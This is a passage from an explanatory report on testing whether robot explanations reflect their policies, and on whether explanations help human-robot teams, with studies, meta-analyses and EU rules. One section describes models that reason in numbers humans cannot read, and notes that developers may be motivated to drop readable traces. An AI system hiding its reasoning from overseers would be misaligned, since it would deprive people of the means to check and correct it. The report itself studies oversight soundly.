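A robot may also justify an action by citing its instruction, as in "I picked up the soup because you asked me to." Researchers can test whether the instruction affected the action by leaving it blank. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) did this with five VLAs in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. The table shows success rates for four of them on two sets of simulated tasks. In the first set, the robot can largely tell what to do from the scene, while in the second it needs the instruction.

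| Model | Scene reveals the task: with instruction | Blank | Scene is ambiguous: with instruction | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |

OpenVLA-OFT would nearly always have picked up the soup without being asked, so its explanation would be false on the first set of tasks but could be true on the second. The fifth model, SmolVLA, fell from 89% to 0% even on the first set, so engineers can't assume that vision outweighs the instruction in every model. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

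A simple classifier could still identify the type of instruction from the networks' internal activity with over 99% accuracy, so a network can carry information that barely affects its behaviour. A display that reads concepts such as "warm patch" from inside a network therefore needs to be tested by intervention, just as a written reason does.

Grant and colleagues also recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and copied it into the network during another. The arm then repeated the recorded movements instead of making the ones the new task required. In tests on a real arm, they moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording. The arm went to the block's old position in all 50 trials, although it found the moved block when no activity was copied in. The copied activity therefore seems to encode a place in the workspace, so "reaching for the block" would be an inaccurate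 description of it.

Some words in an instruction affect a robot's movement more than others. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered instructions for π0.5 and a newer GR00T model and measured the effect inside the part of each network that generates movement. Using synonyms or naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect. Leaving the instruction blank or swapping words such as "left" and "right" had a strong effect. At the junction, "because you told me to go right" would therefore be a safer explanation than "because you asked me to find a child". But the study compared predicted movements with a recorded demonstration, so it shows that direction words affect the movement, not that the robot obeys them.

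Running an intervention on every layer of a network is slow, so researchers often estimate its effect with a mathematical approximation. In the same study, the estimates closely tracked the real effects in GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but not in π0.5 (0.09).

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Some developers are building models that don't reason in text at all. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) argues that words are too coarse for controlling movement. A step such as "search the right corridor" covers many small movements and gives little guidance about the next one. The paper's model reasons in "continuous thoughts", lists of numbers that it never turns into words. On two real robots, its subtask success rates were 40.4% and 26.3% higher than those of π0.5.

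To test whether the reasoning is functional, a second copy of the model receives the numbers during training and has to predict the right movements from them. An operator cannot read or correct reasoning in this form. Engineers could train a narrator to translate the numbers into words, but they would have to check that changing the numbers behind "warm patch" also changes the turn. If hidden reasoning keeps performing better, developers will have a motive to drop written traces, even in models that act on them.

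### Testing maps, surrogates and narrators

Engineers can make saliency maps by altering parts of the image, which is already an intervention. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blur random patches in 100 copies of each image and score each patch by how far the policy's action tends to shift when that patch is blurred.

The usual alternative is to display the network's attention weights, which show where it gathers information but not whether that information affects the action. When Zhang and colleagues disturbed the background of images given to π0.5, changes in their maps correlated more strongly with changes in its actions (0.64 to 0.78) than changes in attention maps did (0.49 to 0.64). The robot also tended to fail at tasks where its actions depended more on the background.

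Each map took about five seconds to produce, while choosing an action took 0.08 seconds, so the method suits an inspection before the mission better than use at the junction. Like other saliency maps, these don't show whether the robot avoids rubble or seeks it out, so engineers would still have to move the rubble and watch the robot.

Engineers should test a surrogate on cases that separate its stated reasons from the features that usually occur with them. Suppose a decision tree sends the robot right whenever the right side is warm, while the network sends it right whenever that side is wide. In buildings where warm corridors are always wide and cool ones are always narrow, the tree matches the network 100% of the time. On an equal mix of the four corridor types in the first table, it matches only 50% of the time. Engineers should report both figures. Hayes and Shah's answers and Madumal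 and colleagues' causal graphs need the same testing.

An outside narrator's sentence has no effect on the robot, so editing it does not show whether it is true. Engineers can remove the cause that the narrator cites and run the policy again in the simulator. They can also test the narrator on policies whose reasons they know, by training one robot to follow heat and another to follow width. Both turn right at a warm, wide corridor and produce the same log. A narrator that works only from the log will give the same reason for both robots, so it must be wrong about at least one. To get both right, it would need more information about each policy, such as how each robot behaved when the corridor was warm but narrow.

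## Whether teams perform better with explanations

An explanation can accurately describe a robot's policy and still slow the team down. A firefighter reading on a tablet why the robot turned right isn't watching the corridor. Supporters argue that explanations are worth the attention, because people who understand a robot can predict it, divide the work sensibly and keep out of its way. Sceptics reply that a capable person can already learn most of this by watching the robot, so an explanation mainly distracts them from their own job.

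Both effects could be real, in which case the result depends on which is larger. Tests of understanding can't show this because they measure only what people gain. Team performance, such as the time taken to finish a job, reflects both the gain and the loss. Most experiments on the SAT model don't answer the question either, because participants judged an agent's recommendations or watched it work instead of sharing the work with it.

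### Building a house with a robot

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) tested both claims in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building with blocks. A person and a software-controlled robot had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces. The robot could chop wood, mine stone and make planks and tools, but only the person could build. They shared materials through a chest and could not talk, but the person could always see the robot's view of the world on their screen.

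The robot's policy consisted of small decision trees with four end points each. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and another used that inference to choose the robot's next action. The researchers wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot study with 30 people to make the robot highly cooperative. Because the explanations came directly from these trees, they described the policy accurately, so inaccuracy could not have caused any harm they did. To repeat this with a learned network, engineers would first need an equally accurate account of how the network works.

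Participants saw one of three displays. The simplest had no explanation. The status display showed the robot's current action and, in some cases, its estimate of what the person was doing. The fullest display showed the decision trees with the active branches highlighted.

In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the experimenters interrupted them with SAGAT questions about the three levels of situation awareness. The table compares each display against giving no explanation.

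| Level | Example of a question | Status text | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the robot doing now? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | Does the robot take account of the wood in the chest? | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Projection | What will the robot do next if the person repeats the current action? | No significant difference | Better (p < 0.05) |

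The status text named the robot's action but did not help people perceive it, presumably because they could already see it in the robot's view. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues report in the supplement to *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* that the tree also supported comprehension better than the status text. Some of that advantage may come from participants remembering what was on the screen, since the tree listed the facts the robot used. The participants were also only watching, so they could study the display without neglecting a task of their own.

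In the second study, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience each built the house alone, then three times with a robot, once with each display. The experimenters told them they would meet three different robots, but all three ran the same policy. Half the participants received explanations of only the robot's actions, while the other half also saw how the robot interpreted the participants' actions.

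The researchers grouped participants into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices" based on two clusters in their solo building times. Novices finished significantly faster with status text than with either the decision tree or no explanation. They were not significantly faster with the tree than with no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without them, and those who saw both parts of the robot's policy were slower than those who saw only the part that chose its actions. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict such a cooperative robot, so the display took up their attention and they learned little from it.

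The researchers split participants into experts and novices after looking at the data. The split is not arbitrary, because it is based on solo builds that participants completed before seeing any explanations. But the groups are small, most of the reported effects were significant only at the 0.05 level, and a different split might have given different results. The finding needs a replication that fixes the dividing line in advance. The experts were people who built quickly in Minecraft, and they did not necessarily know the robot or have experience reading decision trees. A veteran firefighter working with a search robot for the first time might therefore resemble either group.

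The researchers did not measure awareness in the second study because freezing the game would have disrupted the building. They assumed that each display would give players the same awareness it had given people who only watched. Busy players may have understood much less of the tree, which could explain why the tree did not help novices.

Participants' opinions of the robot did not match their building times. They rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent than the robot without explanations, felt closer to it, and thought they worked better with it. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, so a company that asked expert users which version they preferred would probably have chosen one that slowed them down. Trust rose significantly only among participants whose display left out the robot's view of what they were doing. Paleja and colleagues found no significant differences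 in workload on the NASA-TLX.

### Announcing subtasks in a shared kitchen

Fernandes and Sardinha tested explanations from a learned policy. They used Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' hierarchical agents for Overcooked, in which a manager network picks a named subtask for a worker network to carry out. Fernandes and Sardinha kept the original workers and trained a new manager by having it play with copies of itself in one kitchen. Software turned the manager's choices into messages such as "I want to put onion in pot".

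In pilot tests, displaying every choice confused people because the manager chooses again at every step and the messages kept changing. The final version sent a message only when the person blocked the agent's path, when the agent began a subtask essential to the recipe, when it had travelled a set distance since the last message, or when it switched subtasks. It then waited at least six seconds before sending another. Some participants saw each message on the screen for four seconds, and others heard the same words from a speech synthesizer. The researchers expected speech to interfere less with the game, which already kept people's eyes busy.

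Of the 38 people analysed, 14 received no explanations, 14 received text explanations and 10 received audio. Each played four 80-second rounds. People without explanations averaged 125.0 points and those with them averaged 114.2, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Text and audio produced similar scores (p = 0.745). Workload, ratings of teamwork and impressions of the agent did not differ significantly either.

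The study was too small to show that explanations make no difference. Fernandes and Sardinha had aimed for 30 participants because they expected large effects like those in earlier work. They observed a medium effect, a difference of about half a standard deviation. If that were the true effect, a study with these group sizes would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting it, and two equal groups would need about 60 people each for an 80% chance. The scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about four, so a large benefit for players like these seems unlikely.

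Scores rose by an average of 11.2 points per round with audio explanations, 8.0 with text and 5.4 with none. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent faster, although these differences were not significant either (p = 0.236). At these rates, the audio group would have gained about 34 points between the first round and the last, and the group without explanations about 16. If the groups finished level, the audio group must have started about 17 points behind. The explanations could have taught people about the agent, or they could have distracted people at first and then become easier to ignore.

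Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until later rounds, whereas nobody in the audio group reported this. But speech also exposed a problem with the policy. The manager sometimes switched subtasks before the worker had finished, so the agent announced one subtask and then did another. A message that was accurate when sent could therefore be out of date by the time someone had heard it. People who heard the messages tended to rate the agent as less trustworthy, though this could easily have been chance (p = 0.100).

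Almost all the participants were experienced gamers, with 92% rating their familiarity with games at six or more out of ten. They scored lower with explanations, which fits the pattern among the Minecraft experts. But the study had no group of novices for comparison, so it can't show whether experience was the reason.

### Showing what the robot thinks the person wants

Explanations improved coordination more clearly when people and a robot steered together. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied shared autonomy, in which a robot arm helps its user reach a guessed goal, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment with legible motion. The movement is a blend of two commands:

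u = (1 − α) u_h + α u_r

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the robot's command, and α is the robot's share of control, which grows as the robot becomes more confident in its guess.

Suppose the search robot worked this way. The operator steers 30° to the left, but the robot has guessed that the operator wants the right corridor and steers 30° to the right. If α is 0.6, the robot turns 0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × 30 = 6° to the right. The operator can't tell whether the robot has misunderstood or is avoiding rubble. If a display read "Heading for right corridor", the operator would know that the robot had misunderstood and could steer harder to the left until its guess changed.

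The study's 25 participants used a game controller to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling. They did each task without feedback and with each of four kinds of feedback. The simpler visual display put a box around the object or place that the robot thought the person wanted, and the richer one showed every candidate with its probability. The two spoken versions gave the same kinds of information aloud. The software that guessed the person's goal and blended the commands was the same in every condition.

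All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time that the robot's guess matched the person's real goal. They also reduced what Belsare and colleagues call corrective inputs. The four did not differ significantly on either measure, so showing the full list of probabilities had no measurable benefit over showing only the robot's best guess.

The researchers measured corrections indirectly, counting any change in the robot's guess as a "corrective input". They reasoned that the software was fixed, so the guess depended on how people moved the joystick. Fewer changes are a good sign that the person and the robot settled on a goal sooner, but a guess can also change because someone hesitates between two objects. The study had no hypothesis about how long the tasks took, and better agreement doesn't necessarily make the work faster. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people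 put less effort into steering but took longer.

Trust did not rise with the amount of information. Only the single box raised it significantly, from 4.56 out of 7 without feedback to 5.52, and only in the sorting task, where the table was more cluttered. In the shelving task, 52% of participants preferred the display with all the probabilities. In the sorting task, only 16% did, and 48% preferred the single box. Hardly anyone chose the longer spoken messages, which continued while people were trying to steer. People can look at a display when they have a spare moment, but they can't choose when a spoken message plays.

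### Understanding and workload

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, propose a mathematical way to decide how much an explanation should contain. The information bottleneck is a method for shortening a description while keeping whatever helps to predict something of interest. It looks for the short version Z that maximizes

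I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

X is the full description, Z is the short version, and Y is what the person needs to predict. I(X; Z), which the researchers call complexity, is the number of bits of information about X that remain in Z. I(Y; Z) is the number of bits about Y in Z, and β sets the penalty for each bit of complexity. The researchers measure distortion instead of I(Y; Z). Distortion is the average squared error of the best prediction of Y that someone could make from Z.

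Suppose the search robot gives eight equally likely corridors the values 10, 12, 14, 16, 30, 32, 34 and 36, and the crew wants to know which ones it will favour. Engineers could label the corridors on a map in several ways. Each wing of the building has two low-value corridors and two high-value ones.

| Labels on the map | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| The same label for every corridor | 0 bits | 105 |
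| "East wing" and "west wing" | 1 bit | 104 |
| "Low value" and "high value" | 1 bit | 5 |
| Four bands of value | 2 bits | 1 |
| The exact values | 3 bits | 0 |

Dividing the corridors into low and high value takes one bit and removes about 95% of the error. Giving the exact values triples the complexity and removes only the remaining 5% or so. Naming the wing is as complex as naming the value band but barely helps predict where the robot will go. If complexity creates workload and error limits understanding, engineers could decide how much workload to impose and then find the labels that leave the least error.

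Sanneman and colleagues tested those two links in online experiments, each of which analysed data from 45 people. In one, people saw a grid of 25 squares, each worth a different reward to an agent, divided into one to eight coloured regions. They ranked features of the reward by importance, chose the best path across the grid and rated their workload. Some maps grouped squares by reward and others by position, which made a map equally complex but less informative.

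Greater distortion correlated with worse rankings in both versions of the grid (−0.83 and −0.97) and with worse paths (−0.68 and −0.63). Greater complexity correlated with higher workload in one version (0.53), but not significantly in the other (0.23, p = 0.13). The correlation between complexity and workload was significant in the combined data from both versions.

The results were weaker in the other experiment, where the rewards were attached to colours. More distortion was still associated with worse rankings, but not significantly with the paths people chose. The researchers suggest that people struggled because the coloured map was separate from the grid on which they had to plan. An operator would have the same difficulty if corridor values were listed beside a map instead of marked on it.

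These experiments support the link between distortion and understanding better than the link between complexity and workload. They also had no time limit and no second task, so they measured how hard an explanation was to read but not what people missed while reading it. The Minecraft study suggests that this difference matters, because explanations changed how long people took to build but the workload questionnaire detected no effect. Glancing at a tablet for two seconds takes time, even though it may not feel like hard work.

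The method also depends on choosing the right thing to predict. A Minecraft builder mostly needs to know which materials will arrive in the chest, and a short phrase such as "chopping birch wood" is almost enough to predict that. The decision tree shows what the robot would do in other circumstances, which is harder to predict. That could be worth the extra reading for someone who plans several steps ahead or has to correct the policy, but it may be of little use to someone about to lay the next block.

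### The pooled evidence

Reviews of many experiments have found more support for explanations than the Minecraft and kitchen studies did. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) screened 1,575 papers and found 17 that met its criteria. Each compared different amounts of information about how an automated system worked. The search ended in January 2021, before the Minecraft study appeared.

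In six of the 17 experiments, people responded to an agent's proposals. In five, they supervised an agent and could step in, and in six they only monitored it. The review concludes that transparency shows promise for improving awareness and performance without adding to workload when people respond to proposals or supervise an agent. It does not extend this conclusion to monitoring. Only two of all the experiments found an increase in workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other they had more text to read.

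This is good evidence that explanations don't routinely overload people. It is weaker evidence about whether they distract people during shared work, because in many of these experiments the participant's main job was to judge the agent. Reading the reasons for a plan is part of deciding whether to accept it. The review also includes a case in which operators of a simulated nuclear plant detected fewer deviations when separate screens showed what the plant-wide automation was doing.

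*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports the results of a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which goes further than a review by combining the sizes of the effects. The effect sizes are presumably in standard deviations, the usual unit for such comparisons.

| Effect of more transparency on | Overall | Routine work | Recovery when the automation failed |
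|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |

An effect of −0.99 is large. The average person with more transparency would have made fewer errors than about 84% of people with less. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) report in *Transparent systems, opaque results* that the same meta-analysis also found a medium-sized gain in speed and better situation awareness.

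Explanations helped less than half as much when the automation failed, which is when an operator is most needed. They also increased dependence on the automation about four times as much during failures as in routine work. A fire brigade could therefore make fewer mistakes on ordinary searches while its operators still trusted the robot too much when it failed.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and reached a more cautious result. It could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten studies with different displays and tasks may leave too much uncertainty to detect an effect, so this result doesn't show that there is none. Meta-analyses can also disagree because they select different studies and count different measures as performance. The disagreement is a reason for designers not to expect the large average effect from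 any particular display.

### Task, timing and expertise

Differences in what people had to do could explain much of the conflict between these results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that 131 students deciding whether to accept or reject an agent's advice were faster and more accurate, with less workload, when they could see the reasoning behind it. The Minecraft and Overcooked players had to build or cook while the explanations appeared, so looking at them took attention away from the work. Belsare and colleagues' participants were busy too, but they could use what they learned in their next joystick movement. It was also hard for them to tell what the robot had guessed without being shown, whereas Minecraft players could watch the robot chopping wood.

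The time available also matters. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to judge an agent's advice, which is more time than an operator at the junction has. More transparency made them more accurate but did not make up for the harm done by the shorter limit.

Explaining the robot beforehand avoids this competition for attention. Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students which factors a decision aid would consider before they used it to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. The students followed its advice more often and kept a safer distance than people in an earlier experiment. However, the researchers had also changed the aid to account for the rules for passing other ships, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanation alone. In another experiment, showing confidence ratings during the task brought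 no benefit. These results give some support to teaching a crew about the robot's policy before a mission and keeping messages short during it.

Expertise may matter in two separate ways, because people who are good at the task have less to gain from help with it and people who know the robot have less to learn about it. The Minecraft study tested only skill at the task, with a robot designed to be easy to work with. A veteran firefighter might need no explanation of a robot that searches as a good colleague would, but might benefit more than a novice from a warning that a robot ignores narrow corridors. Twelve of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used participants who weren't experts in the field. If explanations mainly help novices, those experiments would overstate their usefulness to a trained crew.

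### An experiment that would decide

None of these studies separates the benefit of understanding a robot from the burden of reading about it. An experiment could do so by adding a group that receives messages that don't help with the task, such as the robot's serial number. These messages would be as long and as frequent as the real explanations and appear in the same place. Suppose such an experiment in Minecraft produced these average building times.

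| Messages during the task | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Useless | 32 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Explanations | 27 minutes | 21 minutes |

If reading messages took novices and experts two minutes each, and understanding the robot saved novices five minutes and experts one, explanations would make novices three minutes faster and experts one minute slower. Supporters and sceptics of explanations would then each be partly right. If experts finished no sooner with explanations than with useless messages, better timing or shorter wording could at most eliminate their slowdown.

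Another group should receive the same information before the task and no messages during it. If its members did better than those who read explanations while building, the problem would be the timing of the explanations, not their content. People have little reason to understand a robot that always cooperates, so the robot should also sometimes make mistakes or do something unexpected. The researchers should report those episodes separately.

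Researchers would need to define experts and novices in advance and recruit many more people than the existing studies did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two displays, they would need about 64 people per display. To have the same chance of detecting that explanations help novices half a standard deviation more than experts, they would need about 125 people in each of four groups, or 500 in total, if each person used only one display. Having everyone use every display would reduce that number, but people would carry what they learned about the robot from one display to the next. Each person would also need several sessions, because a message that slows someone down on the first day may take only a glance by the tenth, or may no longer tell them anything new.

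## Whether laboratory results hold for trained operators and real robots

A fire brigade would struggle to decide what to buy from an experiment run in Minecraft, even one with 500 participants. Many participants so far were students or online volunteers who spent about an hour with an unfamiliar simulated agent. Such studies can reveal that people misread a display or follow bad advice, and designers should fix those faults before anyone uses the display in a fire. The size of a benefit is less likely to carry over, because it depends on what the operator already knows, what else they have to do and how serious a mistake would be.

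### The same job on foot and on a screen

In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) ran the same task in two university buildings and in a virtual copy of them. Participants guarded two servers, one in each building. A small wheeled robot patrolled each server room and alerted the participant's phone when it detected a "hacker". The participant could stop the hacker by coming within a metre. Participants also had to cool the servers. They could do this from a monitoring room until a server passed 80°C, after which they had to walk to it.

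Fourteen people did the job on foot and 14 on a screen, where their character moved at their own measured walking speed. Each person did three 15-minute trials, and the table shows the last one. Any ranks in the table run from lowest to highest across all 28 people, so two identical groups would each average 14.5.

| Measure | Real buildings | Simulation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for keeping hackers out | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.337 |
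| Situation awareness (average rank) | 14.2 | 14.8 | 0.839 |
| Trust (average rank) | 15.4 | 13.6 | 0.58 |
| Overall workload, out of 100 | 69.6 | 58.3 | 0.046 |
| Mental demand (average rank) | 10.2 | 18.8 | 0.004 |
| Physical demand (average rank) | 19.9 | 9.1 | < 0.001 |

The difference in overall workload is weak evidence, since it wasn't significant across the three trials together (p = 0.168). The kind of workload differed more clearly, because people got tired walking between buildings and had to think harder in the simulation.

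The study by Dallas and colleagues is too small to establish their conclusion that simulation is a good stand-in for measuring performance and general human factors. With 14 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 1.1 standard deviations or more, which is very large. However, they cite an earlier comparison of search-and-rescue tasks that also found no significant difference in situation awareness between virtual and real settings.

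The interviews give more reason for caution. In the real buildings, people mostly stayed in the monitoring room and left when they had to. In the simulation, more people patrolled, trying to predict where the next hacker would appear. People in the real buildings described the robots as limited tools, "more like glorified security cameras" or "pagers", and liked to check alerts themselves. Those in the simulation more often called the robot an assistant or a teammate, and trusted it because its alerts had been right. The two researchers who analysed the interviews knew which setting each person had been in, so their expectations may have exaggerated the difference. Some of the difference may also be specific to this simulation software, since several people complained that their character walked too slowly.

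These differences could change how much an explanation helps. People with higher situation awareness performed better in the simulation, but there was no significant link in the real buildings, perhaps because performance there depended more on how fast people could reach a room. If so, a display that improved awareness would help people in the simulation much more than a firefighter already walking as fast as the smoke allows. However, the researchers didn't test whether the link differed between the two settings, and each result is based on 14 people.

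The robots in this study sent alerts but gave no explanations. To find out whether the benefit of explanations carries over to a real building, researchers would have to run the task with and without explanations in both settings. Some trials have used physical robots, such as Jiang and colleagues' test of learned help requests, but most participants in that test were novices.

### Navigators reading a ship's plans

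In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ships' navigators interpret the output of a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. Navigators are trained to judge the situations that an autonomous ship would have to handle. The study used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four displays that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

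More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic made almost everything worse, but a more transparent display cancelled out its effect on comprehension. Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care with time-critical uses. The operator of the robot at the junction has seconds to act, rather than the minutes a ship's supervisor often has.

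Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that the project first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they need, then developed the display in workshops with five. Many laboratory displays instead contain whatever the experimenter thought useful. If the navigators benefited because the display matched their work, a fire brigade would have to do the same research with firefighters to get a similar result.

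The navigators still only had to read the display. They weren't steering a ship of their own at the same time, so the experiment can't show whether they would have missed something outside the window.

### Army pilots and an assistant that takes over tasks

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report dated November 2025, tested 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. On a desktop simulator, they watched warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel tanks, all at once. When their workload, as estimated by a model, crossed a threshold, software could take over one of the four tasks, which it performed at about 80% to 85% of a perfect score.

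Each pilot worked through four 10-minute blocks. In two, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for handing over a task, and let the pilot adjust how the software decided. In the other two, the pilot saw only the switches. The software either suggested a takeover and waited for the pilot to agree, or took the task without waiting.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and harmed awareness, and they recommend leaving it off by default. But most of their averages were better with the panel. The table combines the two handover methods, and a higher score is better in every row except the last.

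| Measure | Without panel | With panel | Written conclusion about the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Harmful |
| Watching the warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Harmful |
| Comprehension (SAGAT) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Harmful |
| Projection (SAGAT) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Harmful |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No significant difference |

The differences in the first four rows are all significant, but only the one in comprehension supports the recommendation. The most likely explanation is that the researchers confused the direction of the scores. They reversed some scores so that a higher number always meant more workload, then seem to have read the reversed scores as if higher were better. They also misstate the direction of the projection scores, which were not reversed, although at one point in the closing pages they credit the panel with "supporting projection".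 A labelling error in the table is also possible. Until the laboratory clears this up, the report is not reliable evidence that transparency harms trained pilots.

The results on handing over tasks are more consistent. Pilots scored 0.84 on comprehension when the software asked first and 0.64 when it took over without asking. Memory may explain part of this gap, because one comprehension question was which tasks had been automated, and people remember a switch they pressed themselves. Perception scores were lower when the software asked first, at 0.56 compared with 0.64. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly. For the search robot, asking first would mean waiting at the junction for permission to turn right. This would help an operator who is watching, but the search would stall if nobody was.

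The study also shows that recruiting professionals closes only part of the gap between laboratory and real conditions. These pilots knew how to fly, but they were new to this software and had to score only 60% on each task in training before starting. The tests also involved no helicopter vibration and no risk of a crash. Vogl and colleagues want to repeat them in better simulators and then in real aircraft.

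Neither experiment included students using the same display, so neither measures the effect of expertise. In one of Pharmer and colleagues' experiments, 56 psychology undergraduates also dealt with ships on collision courses and gained nothing from seeing the system's confidence. But they worked online for about 45 minutes, chose the manoeuvres themselves and saw a confidence rating instead of reasons. Any of these differences could explain why their result differed from the navigators'.

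### Agents that follow a script

The agents in these experiments were also more predictable than a learned policy. Dallas and colleagues' robots followed fixed patrol routes. The pilots' assistant got its workload estimates from a model that had been given the upcoming tasks, and the experimenters staged its mistakes, for instance by playing static after a wrong radio setting.

Scripting a robot's behavior lets experimenters show every participant the same behavior and count the robot's errors. But the script's designers usually write the explanations too, so the experiment measures only what operators can do with accurate explanations. A robot with a learned policy may explain itself inaccurately, so these results are closer to the best case for such a robot than to the expected case.

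Scripted errors are usually spread out, too. If an experimenter makes a search robot choose wrongly at 20 randomly chosen junctions out of 100, participants learn to be a little wary everywhere. A learned policy with the same error rate might be wrong at nearly every narrow corridor and almost nowhere else. An explanation that revealed this pattern would then help operators far more, and one that hid it would do them far more harm. An experiment with scattered errors could miss both effects.

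### After the first few hours

No published study seems to have followed people for weeks while they worked with a robot that explains itself. Dallas and colleagues' participants finished in two hours, and the pilots spent 40 minutes on the measured task. Narayan's grid-world study, in which people returned after about a day, is long for this research.

Reliance can change even within a session. One participant in Dallas and colleagues' study said of the robots, "in the beginning, I was relying on them too much", and later made decisions more independently. But average trust didn't change significantly over the three trials. Vogl and colleagues suspect that trust changes too slowly to measure in a short experiment, and call for studies that follow operators as they gain experience.

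The length of an experiment matters most when errors are rare. Suppose the search robot chooses wrongly once in 100 junctions and passes 20 junctions in a session. The chance that a participant sees at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This is why experimenters make their robots err so often. A real operator might see 200 good turns before the first bad one, and by then may have stopped reading the robot's reasons. Or the operator may have learned the robot's habits so well that the bad turn stands out without any message. Short experiments can't show which is more common, though the value of explanations depends heavily on it.

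### What the standard and the law ask for

Engineers and regulators have already acted without that evidence. IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets separate scales for users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses. The scale for users runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

| Level | What the user gets | For the search robot's operator |
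|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written information about how the system behaves | A manual on how it chooses corridors |
| 2 | Interactive training | Drills in a simulator |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it just did | "Why did you turn right?" |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it would do | "What would you do if the left side were warmer?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | A commentary that gets shorter when the operator is busy |

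Each level describes a feature of the system and sets no score that users must reach. Hayes and Shah's question-answering software offers roughly what levels 3 and 4 describe. An inspector could confirm this by asking it questions, but would not learn whether the answers accurately reflected the policy or whether a firefighter could use them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

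No robot maker has to comply with Article 14 yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

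Many robots count as machinery, so these duties will apply to them through the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

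The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which is one factor in whether an AI system is high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only assists the user or improves efficiency doesn't qualify. A vision system that stops the search robot before it hits someone would clearly count. A policy that picks the quicker corridor might not, even though a trapped person could die if it chooses the wrong one.

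### Whether a test could show compliance

Several measures from the research match parts of Article 14, but each leaves something out.

| What the operator must be able to do | Closest measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do | Predicting its actions, with its mistakes scored separately | Situations that nobody tested |
| Notice abnormal behaviour | SAGAT questions, or finding a fault in a recording | Noticing a fault without a prompt to look for one |
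| Stay aware of over-reliance | Share of wrong decisions accepted | Whether operators know they are doing it |
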